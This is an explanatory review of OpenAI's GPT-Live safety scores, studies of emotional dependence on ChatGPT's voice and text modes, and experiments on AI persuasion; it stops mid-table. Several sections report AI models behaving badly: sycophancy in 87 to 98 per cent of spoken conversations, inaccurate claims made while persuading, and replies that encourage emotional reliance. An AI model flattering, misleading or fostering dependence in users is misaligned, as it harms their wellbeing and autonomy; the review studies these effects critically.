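OpenAI first published scores for emotional reliance for its text models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a standard test for it. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. For GPT-Live, it built new tests around the ways people use voice.

For one set of tests, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, removed personal information, generated the new model's response to each and judged whether that response was safe. For the other set, it wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. Scores run up to 1.00, and higher is better. The table gives the results most relevant to vulnerable users, with each GPT-Live model next to the model it replaced.

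| Risk | Source of prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance | synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm | real users | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm | synthetic | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mental health | real users | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
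| Mental health | synthetic | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | real users | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content | synthetic | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

OpenAI's announcement also lists violence as a focus of testing. The nearest category in the card is gore, which OpenAI tested only with synthetic prompts. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 against 0.61 for its predecessor, and the mini model scored 0.96 against 0.80.

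Both new models improved on self-harm in both sets. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 with synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 with real users' conversations, where the mini model's score stayed at 0.78. If, as seems likely, the scores are shares of acceptable responses, GPT-Live-1's failure rate on real conversations rose from 12 to 18 per cent.

OpenAI notes that this drop is not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. But the card doesn't give the number of conversations, so it's hard to tell how reassuring this is. By a rough calculation that treats the two models' results as independent samples, a drop of this size would be significant with about 270 conversations per model, and a smaller test could easily miss a real drop.

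OpenAI built the set of conversations around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not responded ideally. This should favour the newer model, GPT-Live-1, because the set concentrates on the older model's known weaknesses. That makes GPT-Live-1's lack of improvement on emotional reliance more notable. The selection may also have inflated some of its gains in other categories.

OpenAI says the gap between the two sets arises because its synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed dangers, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. It adds that failures in real conversations can be subtler and less severe. Reliance may be an especially hard case, since an affectionate reply could be kind in one conversation and feed a harmful habit in another. If so, training on obvious examples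 would help little with the common ones.

It is also unclear how much of this testing involved tone of voice. For the real conversations, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio and then generated the model's response, so GPT-Live may have received the recording or only the transcript. It certainly received the synthetic prompts as audio, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the artificial speakers sounded lonely or upset. A model that responds well to "I have nobody else" in a neutral voice might respond badly when the speaker is crying.

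### From single replies to months of use

These tests measure the model's behaviour, so they can show whether GPT-Live encourages callers to depend on it emotionally, for instance by presenting itself as a substitute for friends, but not whether callers become dependent. Someone could grow dependent on an assistant that never gives a bad answer, just because it is always available and pleasant to talk to. Many others could hear a reply that encourages dependence and be unaffected by it.

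The tests based on real use are better than short scripted exchanges because they often include long conversation histories. But the user in the recording was responding to an earlier system, and can't react to GPT-Live's interruptions, its "mhmm" or its tone. Simulated users can partly solve this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for one of the text models behind GPT-Live, includes mental-health tests with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers, but the GPT-Live card reports no such test in speech.

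Measurements from live use would give a better estimate of the actual risk. In the system card for its text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes between tests before release, which concentrate on conversations near the worst case, and measurements after release, which can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. The GPT-Live scores come from tests before release. The GPT-Live card warns that they don't reflect rates in ordinary use, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 18 per cent of emotional conversations go wrong. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it said it was introducing longer-term measurement of emotional reliance, which is the kind of evidence the card lacks.

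OpenAI also graded its own product: it chose the conversations, decided what counted as a good answer and selected the results to publish. It has good reasons not to release users' private recordings, but it could publish the number of cases, its grading rules and some of the synthetic prompts. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the tests. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, and not with rival voice systems. GPT-Live could still be worse than a competitor even if it improves on Advanced Voice Mode.

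None of this means the figures are wrong. OpenAI published the unfavourable result on emotional reliance and drew attention to it, which a company trying only to look good might have avoided. In its gentler summary for the public, OpenAI said GPT-Live performed "comparably to or better than" the old system in nearly all areas. Someone who read only that announcement wouldn't learn that emotional reliance was the exception for the larger model.

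### Changes since the launch

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding an inaudible marker called SynthID to supported audio from GPT-Live, and its public checking tool can now detect the marker in a recording. This could help expose a fake voice message after someone has received it, but it does not address users' attachment to a voice they already know is artificial.

Other companies gained access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September. In ChatGPT, the model uses nine preset voices and only OpenAI's own text models. Outside developers have a wider choice of voices and can apply for a custom one. OpenAI explains that they can also pair GPT-Live with another company's text model. The July scores are for the voice models working with OpenAI's text models, so they may not hold when the text model is from another company. But the release also lets independent researchers run their own spoken tests on the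 voice model.

OpenAI made a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, available to developers on 19 November, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for this model, so the July scores should not be used to describe it.

OpenAI announced on 10 November that Standard and Advanced Voice Mode would disappear from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Users who fought to keep Standard in 2025 will lose it this time unless OpenAI reverses its decision again. People who had chosen either mode will move to GPT-Live automatically, but video and screen sharing will continue to use Advanced Voice Mode for now.

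Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI also plans to put GPT-Live into a portable smart speaker without a screen. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, which summarises the report, OpenAI intends to unveil the speaker before the end of 2026 and sell it from early 2027, and the speaker will learn about its owner over time. Without a screen, GPT-Live could no longer display a helpline number while it talks, and would have to read the number aloud to someone who may be too upset to remember it.

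## The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional dependence in text and voice

OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live cover the model's replies, not its effect on users. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT's users. In the first, which used ChatGPT's own records of real use, signs of emotion appeared several times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the second, a four-week trial with 981 volunteers, typing or talking made no significant difference to how lonely or dependent users became.

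These seemingly contradictory results could both be correct. The researchers assigned the trial's participants to talk or type, whereas ChatGPT's users normally choose, and those who choose to talk may want something different from it.

### How software searched for emotion

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* so that they could study private conversations without reading them. Each classifier is a set of instructions for a language model to check one thing about a conversation, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The model outputs yes, no or unsure, and the researchers receive only these labels.

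Five of the classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use, and possible dependence on the model for emotional support. Problematic use means compulsive or excessive use that harms the user's life. The other 20 look for more specific cues. Twelve examine the user's messages, for example for affection or requests for support, six examine the assistant's messages, and two examine a message together with its reply. The software runs these 20 only if a related broad classifier has detected its theme, which reduces computation enough to make the method practical for millions of conversations.

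Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of examples and expected some mistakes. They treat the results as a general description of how people use ChatGPT, not as a reliable judgement of any one conversation. The classifiers work only on English text, including transcripts of speech, so they miss any emotion users express only through tone of voice.

### Three to ten times as many cues in voice

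The researchers first tried the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, held in text, Standard Voice Mode or Advanced Voice Mode. Most classifiers detected their cue three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

The higher rate in voice does not show that speaking makes people emotional, because nobody assigned these users to voice. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula will almost certainly type, while someone who wants company on a drive home will talk. The typed conversations probably included a lot of coding and copy-editing, in which people rarely mention feelings, so the rate would be higher in voice even if speech had no effect.

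Conversation length could also explain part of the gap, if people exchange more messages when they talk than when they type. In the basic version of the method, one message is enough to flag a whole conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged. If every message had a 1 per cent chance of setting off a classifier, about 10 per cent of 10-message conversations would be flagged, compared with about 33 per cent of 40-message conversations. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

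Standard Voice Mode triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode. This fits poorly with the theory that expressive speech produces the emotion, because Standard was the older, less expressive chain of models. Phang and colleagues suggest that people weren't yet used to Advanced Voice Mode, which was only a few months old. The users who stayed with Standard may also have been unusually fond of it, as the protest of 2025 later suggested.

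### Heavy users

The main part of the platform study covered only Advanced Voice Mode. From late 2024, the researchers added each day's 1,000 heaviest users of the feature, by number of messages, to a list of "power users", who stayed on it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and the researchers followed some 6,000 heavy users for three months.

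Emotional cues were generally more common among the power users. Both groups had chosen voice, so the comparison is between heavy and ordinary use and can't show how voice differs from text. One very long day of use was also enough to qualify someone as a power user, so the group could have included both a person who spent one Sunday rehearsing a speech with ChatGPT and a person who confided in it every night.

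In mid-November 2024, OpenAI invited both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. Power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. In both groups, only a minority considered it a friend, and only a minority preferred it to people.

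The survey missed some of the most relevant users. OpenAI offered it in a pop-up window on ChatGPT's website, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone couldn't have seen it, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People who did see the survey could ignore it, and those who felt embarrassed about an attachment might well have done so.

Phang and colleagues conclude that most people use ChatGPT neutrally or for tasks, and that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. Such a group is easy to miss in an average. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would have been more than 400,000 people.

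### The four-week trial

MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned people in the trial to talk or type to a chatbot, to see how this affected them. They have published two versions of the paper, with different conclusions. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is dated 25 March 2025. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

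The 981 participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice) and one of three conversation types, making nine groups. Some participants received a personal topic by email every day, some received a non-personal topic, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked.

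The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and set no upper limit. People who talked to it used it for longer than people who typed, and those who typed averaged less than five minutes a day.

| Mode | Average daily use | Increase over text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 28 per cent |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 42 per cent |

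Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and relatives, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The dependence questionnaire was adapted from a scale of emotional dependence on another person. Problematic use was measured with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which includes preoccupation with ChatGPT, lost sleep, neglected tasks and hiding one's use from others.

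Neither the mode nor the conversation type had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to have higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. The last two findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or to trust it.

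### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The trial had about 327 people in each mode, which by a rough calculation gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two modes. Psychologists usually call a difference of that size small, and it is smaller than the significant effects of voice on judgements of a speaker's mind in the experiments with political opponents. A medium or large average effect of voice is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but the trial could have missed a small one.

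Participants used ChatGPT fairly lightly, however. Over four weeks, the text group averaged about two hours each and the engaging-voice group just under three, which a heavy user could reach in a weekend. The sample was also small for studying people who are unusually prone to depend on a chatbot. If one adult in a hundred is, the study included about ten of them, or roughly one in each of its nine groups.

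Many people also dropped out or broke the rules. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that 2,539 people enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and 981 remained in the final analysis. The researchers removed 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for lacking the first or last survey, 101 for using the chatbot too little and 29 for typing when they had been assigned to voice. They had set these rules in advance, but the exclusions can still distort a comparison. If people who disliked speaking aloud to a machine were more likely to give up, those left in the voice groups would be unusually willing to do it. Anyone who stopped because the conversations were upsetting would also be missing from the results.

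Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare ways of using it but can't show whether using it at all makes people more or less lonely. If everyone's loneliness had risen, the cause might have been ChatGPT, the season, or filling in weekly surveys about loneliness.

About 70 per cent of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice feature, so the trial mostly captured their first month with it. They also used a turn-based model from 2024, and the results might differ with GPT-Live.

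### Why comparing people at equal usage misleads

The first version of the paper was more favourable to voice. Fang and colleagues reported that, at the same amount of daily use, people who talked to ChatGPT scored better on loneliness and dependence than people who typed, although this advantage faded with heavy use. Phang and colleagues likewise wrote in their summary of the trial that voice was associated with better emotional well-being once they controlled for time spent using ChatGPT.

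Random assignment had already made the groups comparable, even if they later spent different amounts of time with the chatbot. The voice itself may affect how much time people spend, so adjusting for that time can hide a harm or suggest a benefit that doesn't exist.

In a hypothetical example, each group is half casual users, who score 1 for dependence, and half devoted users, who score 3. Nothing about the chatbot changes either score. The only effect of voice is that everybody spends two more minutes a day with the chatbot.

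| Kind of user | Minutes by text | Minutes by voice | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Devoted | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The average dependence score is 2 in both the text and voice groups, which correctly shows that voice has no effect. But among people who spend six minutes a day, those in the text group are the devoted users, who score 3, and those in the voice group are the casual users, who score 1. Comparing only these people makes voice appear to reduce dependence by two points, although it hasn't changed anyone's score.

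A regression, the usual statistical tool for such adjustments, produces the same error. Within each group, two extra minutes go with two extra points of dependence, so the regression attributes one point to each minute. At that rate, the voice group should score two points higher than the text group because it has two extra minutes. The groups actually score the same, so the regression attributes the missing two points to a benefit of voice. It also makes the minutes look harmful, although they have no effect in this example.

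The opposite error arises if long use does cause dependence. Suppose each extra daily minute adds 0.1 points, and voice does harm only by keeping people talking. The engaging voice group spent 1.81 extra minutes, so voice would raise dependence by about 0.18 points. Comparing groups at equal minutes would remove that difference. But a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use voice mode needs to know about the whole 0.18, because using voice would also make the conversations longer.

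In the real trial, usage time differed less between modes than in the first example and people varied in many more ways, so any bias would have been smaller too. It would still favour the voice modes, which people used for longer. The result at equal usage is therefore weak evidence that voice protects anybody. Fang and colleagues no longer report such an advantage in their revised abstract.

Measuring minutes of use could help answer the narrower question of whether a minute of talking affects people differently from a minute of typing. To test this properly, researchers would have to assign how long people use the chatbot as well as whether they talk or type. Even then, a minute wouldn't hold the same amount of conversation in both modes, because people can read a reply faster than they can listen to it, but most speak faster than they type.

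### Who chooses voice and what voice does

Fang and colleagues assigned participants to text or voice at random, and those who typed disclosed more about themselves than those who talked. This suggests that speaking itself doesn't explain why emotional cues were far more common in voice on the platform, where people chose their mode. The simplest explanation is that people in an emotional mood, or with emotional habits, are more likely to pick voice.

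Self-disclosure and the platform's emotional cues are different measures, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The circumstances also differed. People who choose to talk to ChatGPT can wait until they are alone, while the participants had a daily task to finish and may have had family in the next room. Typing also gives people time to decide how to phrase something painful.

People's choice of partner may affect how they experience a conversation as well as who takes part. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, and participants knew which they had. The final analysis included 944 people. Among those who had wanted the AI, people who got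 it were more satisfied than people who got a human, by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who had wanted a human but got the AI felt no more empathy from it than other participants felt from a human.

A language model rated the AI's messages as about equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI. People apparently interpreted similar replies differently depending on what they had hoped for.

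If voice works similarly, a trial that assigns it to people who didn't choose it could underestimate its effect on people who do. The trial therefore can't show that voice is harmless to lonely people who regularly choose it, even though the platform data can't show that voice causes emotional dependence. Researchers could combine the two designs by asking people which mode they prefer before assigning one at random, as Shi and colleagues did with human and AI partners.

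### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

Both the platform study and the trial linked heavy use to signs of dependence. Heavy use could cause dependence if it replaced time with friends or made human company seem tiresome by comparison. But loneliness may also lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. A divorce or a move to a new city could increase both loneliness and chatbot use without either causing the other. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start of the trial tended to have worse outcomes at the end, so at least some of the difference between people predated the trial.

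Following people for longer helps establish what came first. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after they had taken part in another experiment. In that experiment, in the summer of 2024, 89 people were asked to talk to a chatbot about matters such as stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group reported more attachment to the chatbot and felt more empathy from it, but neither group became measurably more dependent.

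After the five weeks, participants had also rated four reasons for using AI: escaping from problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. All four predicted problematic use a year later. This link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties, and less by how often they used it, even among people whose original motive was practical. Of the personal characteristics that Suh and colleagues examined, which included loneliness, only age reliably predicted problematic use.

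This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the reverse explanation, in which lonely people become the problem users. A sample of 114 could easily miss a modest effect of loneliness. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they rated their motives. The last survey measured emotional use and problematic use together, so either could have led to the other. The study also concerned chatbots in general, so it can't show whether talking carries a different risk from typing.

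Other research has found both benefits and harms. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing personal relationship, temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. They also cite work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that people often turned to such chatbots because they were lonely, and that continued use could then deepen their disconnection from people offline. In that case, loneliness and chatbot use would each contribute to the other, and a chatbot that relieves loneliness in the short term could still prolong it.

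Only an experiment that assigns people different amounts of chatbot use can reliably separate these explanations. The five-week experiment of 2024 came close by asking one group to use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, but the other group had no assigned amount and could use chatbots freely. The experiment also had only 149 participants.

### Whom people would rather talk to

At the beginning and end of the four-week trial, the researchers asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could pick more than one. Shi and colleagues report that the share who chose a chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent over the trial, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

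The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Conversation type | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 per cent | 82.6 → 72.3 per cent |
| Open-ended | 24.9 → 34.4 per cent | 80.5 → 75.1 per cent |
| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 per cent | 83.1 → 81.6 per cent |

People in the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same surveys, but their preferences hardly changed. Familiarity with the chatbot is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Something about discussing personal matters with it made people more willing to do so again.

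But the groups already differed before the first conversation, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. With roughly 327 people in each, a gap that large would arise by chance well under one time in a hundred. People may have dropped out of the groups at different rates, or known their topic when they answered the first survey. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The other two experiments make the general finding more credible. After one five-minute text chat, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

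These findings are not effects of voice. Shi and colleagues treat the mode as irrelevant to their question, and their main analysis adjusts for it instead of comparing voice with text. A preference is also not the same as dependence. Even among participants who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT for a month, far more still chose a human than a chatbot.

The researchers draw a bolder conclusion in a policy paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), arguing that people rarely set out to find emotional support from a machine. A worker might ask for help with a tense email, complain about a colleague, receive a kind reply and confide a little more the next time. Each good experience makes the person more likely to confide again, which the researchers call path dependence. They cite a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for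 emotional support, and company reports that such support makes up about 3 per cent of conversations with general-purpose chatbots.

The account is plausible, and it would explain why Suh and colleagues found emotional use so important even among people with practical motives. But the trial supports it less directly than the policy paper suggests. The researchers emailed the personal group a personal topic every day, so its members didn't start personal conversations by accident. The open-ended group is the better test. The share of that group choosing a human fell by 5.4 percentage points, which was not significantly different from the change in the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues also describe the conversations as having "no special emotional design", although the researchers configured the voice in a third of the trial's conditions to be engaging and expressive.

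### The dispute over "attachment"

People who write about chatbots often call these bonds attachment. In everyday English, the word can mean fondness, even for an object, but psychologists usually mean something narrower, which goes back to the British psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on children and their parents. A child who is attached to a parent seeks that parent out when frightened, feels safe enough to explore when the parent is present, and protests when they are apart. Adults can have similar bonds with partners and close friends, and the particular person matters.

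By that standard, the evidence from these studies is thin. Liking a chatbot, trusting it or choosing it for personal conversations doesn't show that losing it would hurt the user, or that another chatbot wouldn't do just as well. In the 2024 experiment, people's reported attachment to their chatbots rose over five weeks while their dependence did not, so the two questionnaires evidently measured different things. A better test would be to take the chatbot away. Suh and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind for companion chatbots, from research in which changes to an established companion left users feeling distress, rejection or loss. For ChatGPT's voice mode, the nearest equivalents are the protest over Standard Voice Mode and the survey's finding of slightly greater distress at changes among power users. Neither shows how many users would suffer lasting distress.

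The same disagreement applies to the term "problematic use". Researchers adapted the questionnaires that measure it from ones for gaming, smartphones and the internet, which borrowed from the criteria for addiction. Critics cited by Suh and colleagues object to treating intensive use of ChatGPT as a disorder without clear evidence that people have lost control of their use, suffer distress and can no longer function normally.

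Whether a heavy user counts as having a problem can depend on which questions are asked. Suh and colleagues left two items out of their problematic-use score: feeling anxious and irritable without access to AI, and trying to cut down and failing. This was reasonable, because the same survey covered both under dependence. But critics want to see signs much like these before anyone speaks of a disorder, so a high score on the remaining items is harder to interpret.

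## Experiments on persuasion by an AI voice

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, but a single conversation can change someone's opinion. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have shown that typed chatbots can do this. AI systems that speak can also change opinions, but there is still little evidence on whether an AI's argument persuades people more when they hear it than when they read it.

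### Persuasion in typed conversations

Two large studies of persuasion by chatbots came out in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults type to one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. In one experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

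The researchers also gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

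Information about the user helped much less, adding 0.43 points on average. A speech-to-speech model could, in principle, also tailor its arguments to what it hears in the user's voice. If this adds as little as tailoring did in text, the danger is modest. However, the models in the study had information such as people's age, politics and initial opinion, which is different from hearing that someone is upset.

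About a fifth of the models' claims were inaccurate, and the share rose with several of the methods that made models more persuasive. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. According to the AI news site AIhub, voters held typed conversations with the chatbots about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 Americans took part. After about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*,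 from the think tank AEI, puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. Lin and colleagues also found that facts mattered far more than personalisation.

### OpenAI's audio tests of 2024

OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's voice more than a year earlier on over 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Some listened to a recorded clip, and others held a live conversation. OpenAI compared the AI with human speakers in both formats and measured changes in which party people would hypothetically support. GPT-4o's clips had 78 per cent of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person.

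These ratios don't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. If the human clips had moved people by 2 points and the human conversations by 4, GPT-4o's clips would have moved them by about 1.6 points and its conversations by 2.6. The AI's conversations would then be more persuasive than its clips, despite their lower percentage. Almost none of the effect remained a week later, when OpenAI measured 0.8 per cent for the AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for the AI clips.

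OpenAI tested voice and text in different ways, so its ratings of low risk for voice and medium risk for text aren't evidence that text persuades more. For text, it compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on particular political topics. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases, and its score only just reached medium.

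The comparison with human speakers is also out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. But everyone in those experiments had to type. The researchers note that people may be more or less persuasive when they can speak, and leave this for future work.

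### A small study that traced beliefs

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also asked participants for their opinion after each of the AI's messages. Participants discussed statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. About half of the people whose opinions the researchers traced hardly changed their views, while the other half shifted considerably early on and then moved partly back.

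One group of 24 people could speak to the AI and heard its replies from a speech synthesiser. Their opinions moved significantly more than those of a control group, whose members discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p = 0.002). This is fair evidence that an AI can persuade people when they hear its replies. But judging by the group sizes, the control group had only nine people, so any estimate of the effect's size is very uncertain.

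The study can't show whether sound made the AI more persuasive. The groups that typed also moved more than the control group, and the main tests compared each group with the control group, not audio with text. The most comparable text group had 32 people. By a rough calculation, comparing them with the 24 people in the audio group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is more than a medium effect. To detect a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

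The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so some or even most of the persuasion may have come from reading the arguments rather than hearing them.

### Spoken conversations about feminism

A larger experiment, reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), used speech alone. The researchers asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three groups then spoke with an AI for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and gave it no position with the third. A fourth group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. GPT-4o generated the replies and a separate synthesiser spoke them, but participants could interrupt as they would on a telephone call.

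| The AI's instructions | Shift compared with the group that had no AI |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

On a 100-point scale, the largest shift would be 9.6 points, close to the 9 points for typed conversations with GPT-4o in the *Science* study. The comparison is loose because Frantzi and colleagues used a single topic and told the model only to hold its position, while the *Science* study covered hundreds of issues and told the models to persuade. Still, the similar results give no sign that speech makes an AI several times more persuasive.

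The model introduced evidence in 98 per cent of conversations when arguing that feminism had not gone far enough and in 88 per cent when arguing that it had gone too far. When arguing the second position, it also hedged more, changed the subject more often, and engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. This fits the finding from typed conversations that much of an AI's persuasive effect comes from the information it gives. But Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for one side.

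Participants found the AI about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although their opinions moved much more in one direction than in the other.

The AI also moved opinions when it had no assigned position, so a voice assistant doesn't need a persuasive purpose to influence its users. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for unprompted persuasion in simulated typed conversations about everyday questions. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI messages, most often an appeal to logic. The figure is so high partly because their list of techniques was broad and included encouragement. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53 per cent of the AI's messages, compared with about 20 per cent overall. Tone of voice plausibly matters more for encouragement than for logic, so speech could make more of a difference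 in these conversations.

### Why a voice might persuade more

The argument that voice can make an AI more persuasive starts with studies of human speakers. The psychologist Norman Miller and colleagues reported in 1976 that people found fast speakers more credible and more persuasive than slow ones. In 2020, Alex Van Zant and Jonah Berger found that people trying to persuade with their voice tended to speak louder and vary their volume, which made them sound more confident and made them more persuasive.

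These findings apply to AI only if an AI voice can sound confident and listeners respond to it as they would to a person. Developers can already set an agent's pace and tone, so the first condition is largely met. The second is doubtful. Van Zant and Berger argue that a confident voice persuades because it signals that the speaker holds the view. A listener who thinks that an AI system has no views could ignore that signal. However, people in Nass and Lee's online bookshop experiment liked the reviews more when a plainly synthetic voice suited their personality. A direct test would have the same AI voice deliver the same words confidently to some listeners and hesitantly to others.

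Warmth is another possible advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker. Frantzi and colleagues checked their transcripts for sycophancy, defined as flattering or agreeing with users and avoiding any real challenge. They found it in 87 to 98 per cent of conversations, depending on the group. People whose AI was sycophantic enjoyed the conversation more and thought the AI agreed with them more, but their opinions didn't move further. So few conversations were free of sycophancy that the study could easily have missed an effect. The study also measured warmth from the words alone, so it can't show what a warm tone would do.

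Research on people talking to one another also gives this argument little support. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites an experiment in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, and research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages.

### Why a voice might persuade less

The opposing argument is that persuasion depends on the number of claims, and speech delivers fewer claims per minute than text. The 2026 experiments provide good evidence for the first point. The researchers made AI models that normally wrote long replies almost instantly write as briefly and slowly as elite debaters. They also coached the debaters by letting them study the AI that had beaten them.

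| Persuader, in typed conversation | Words per message | Delay before replying | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |
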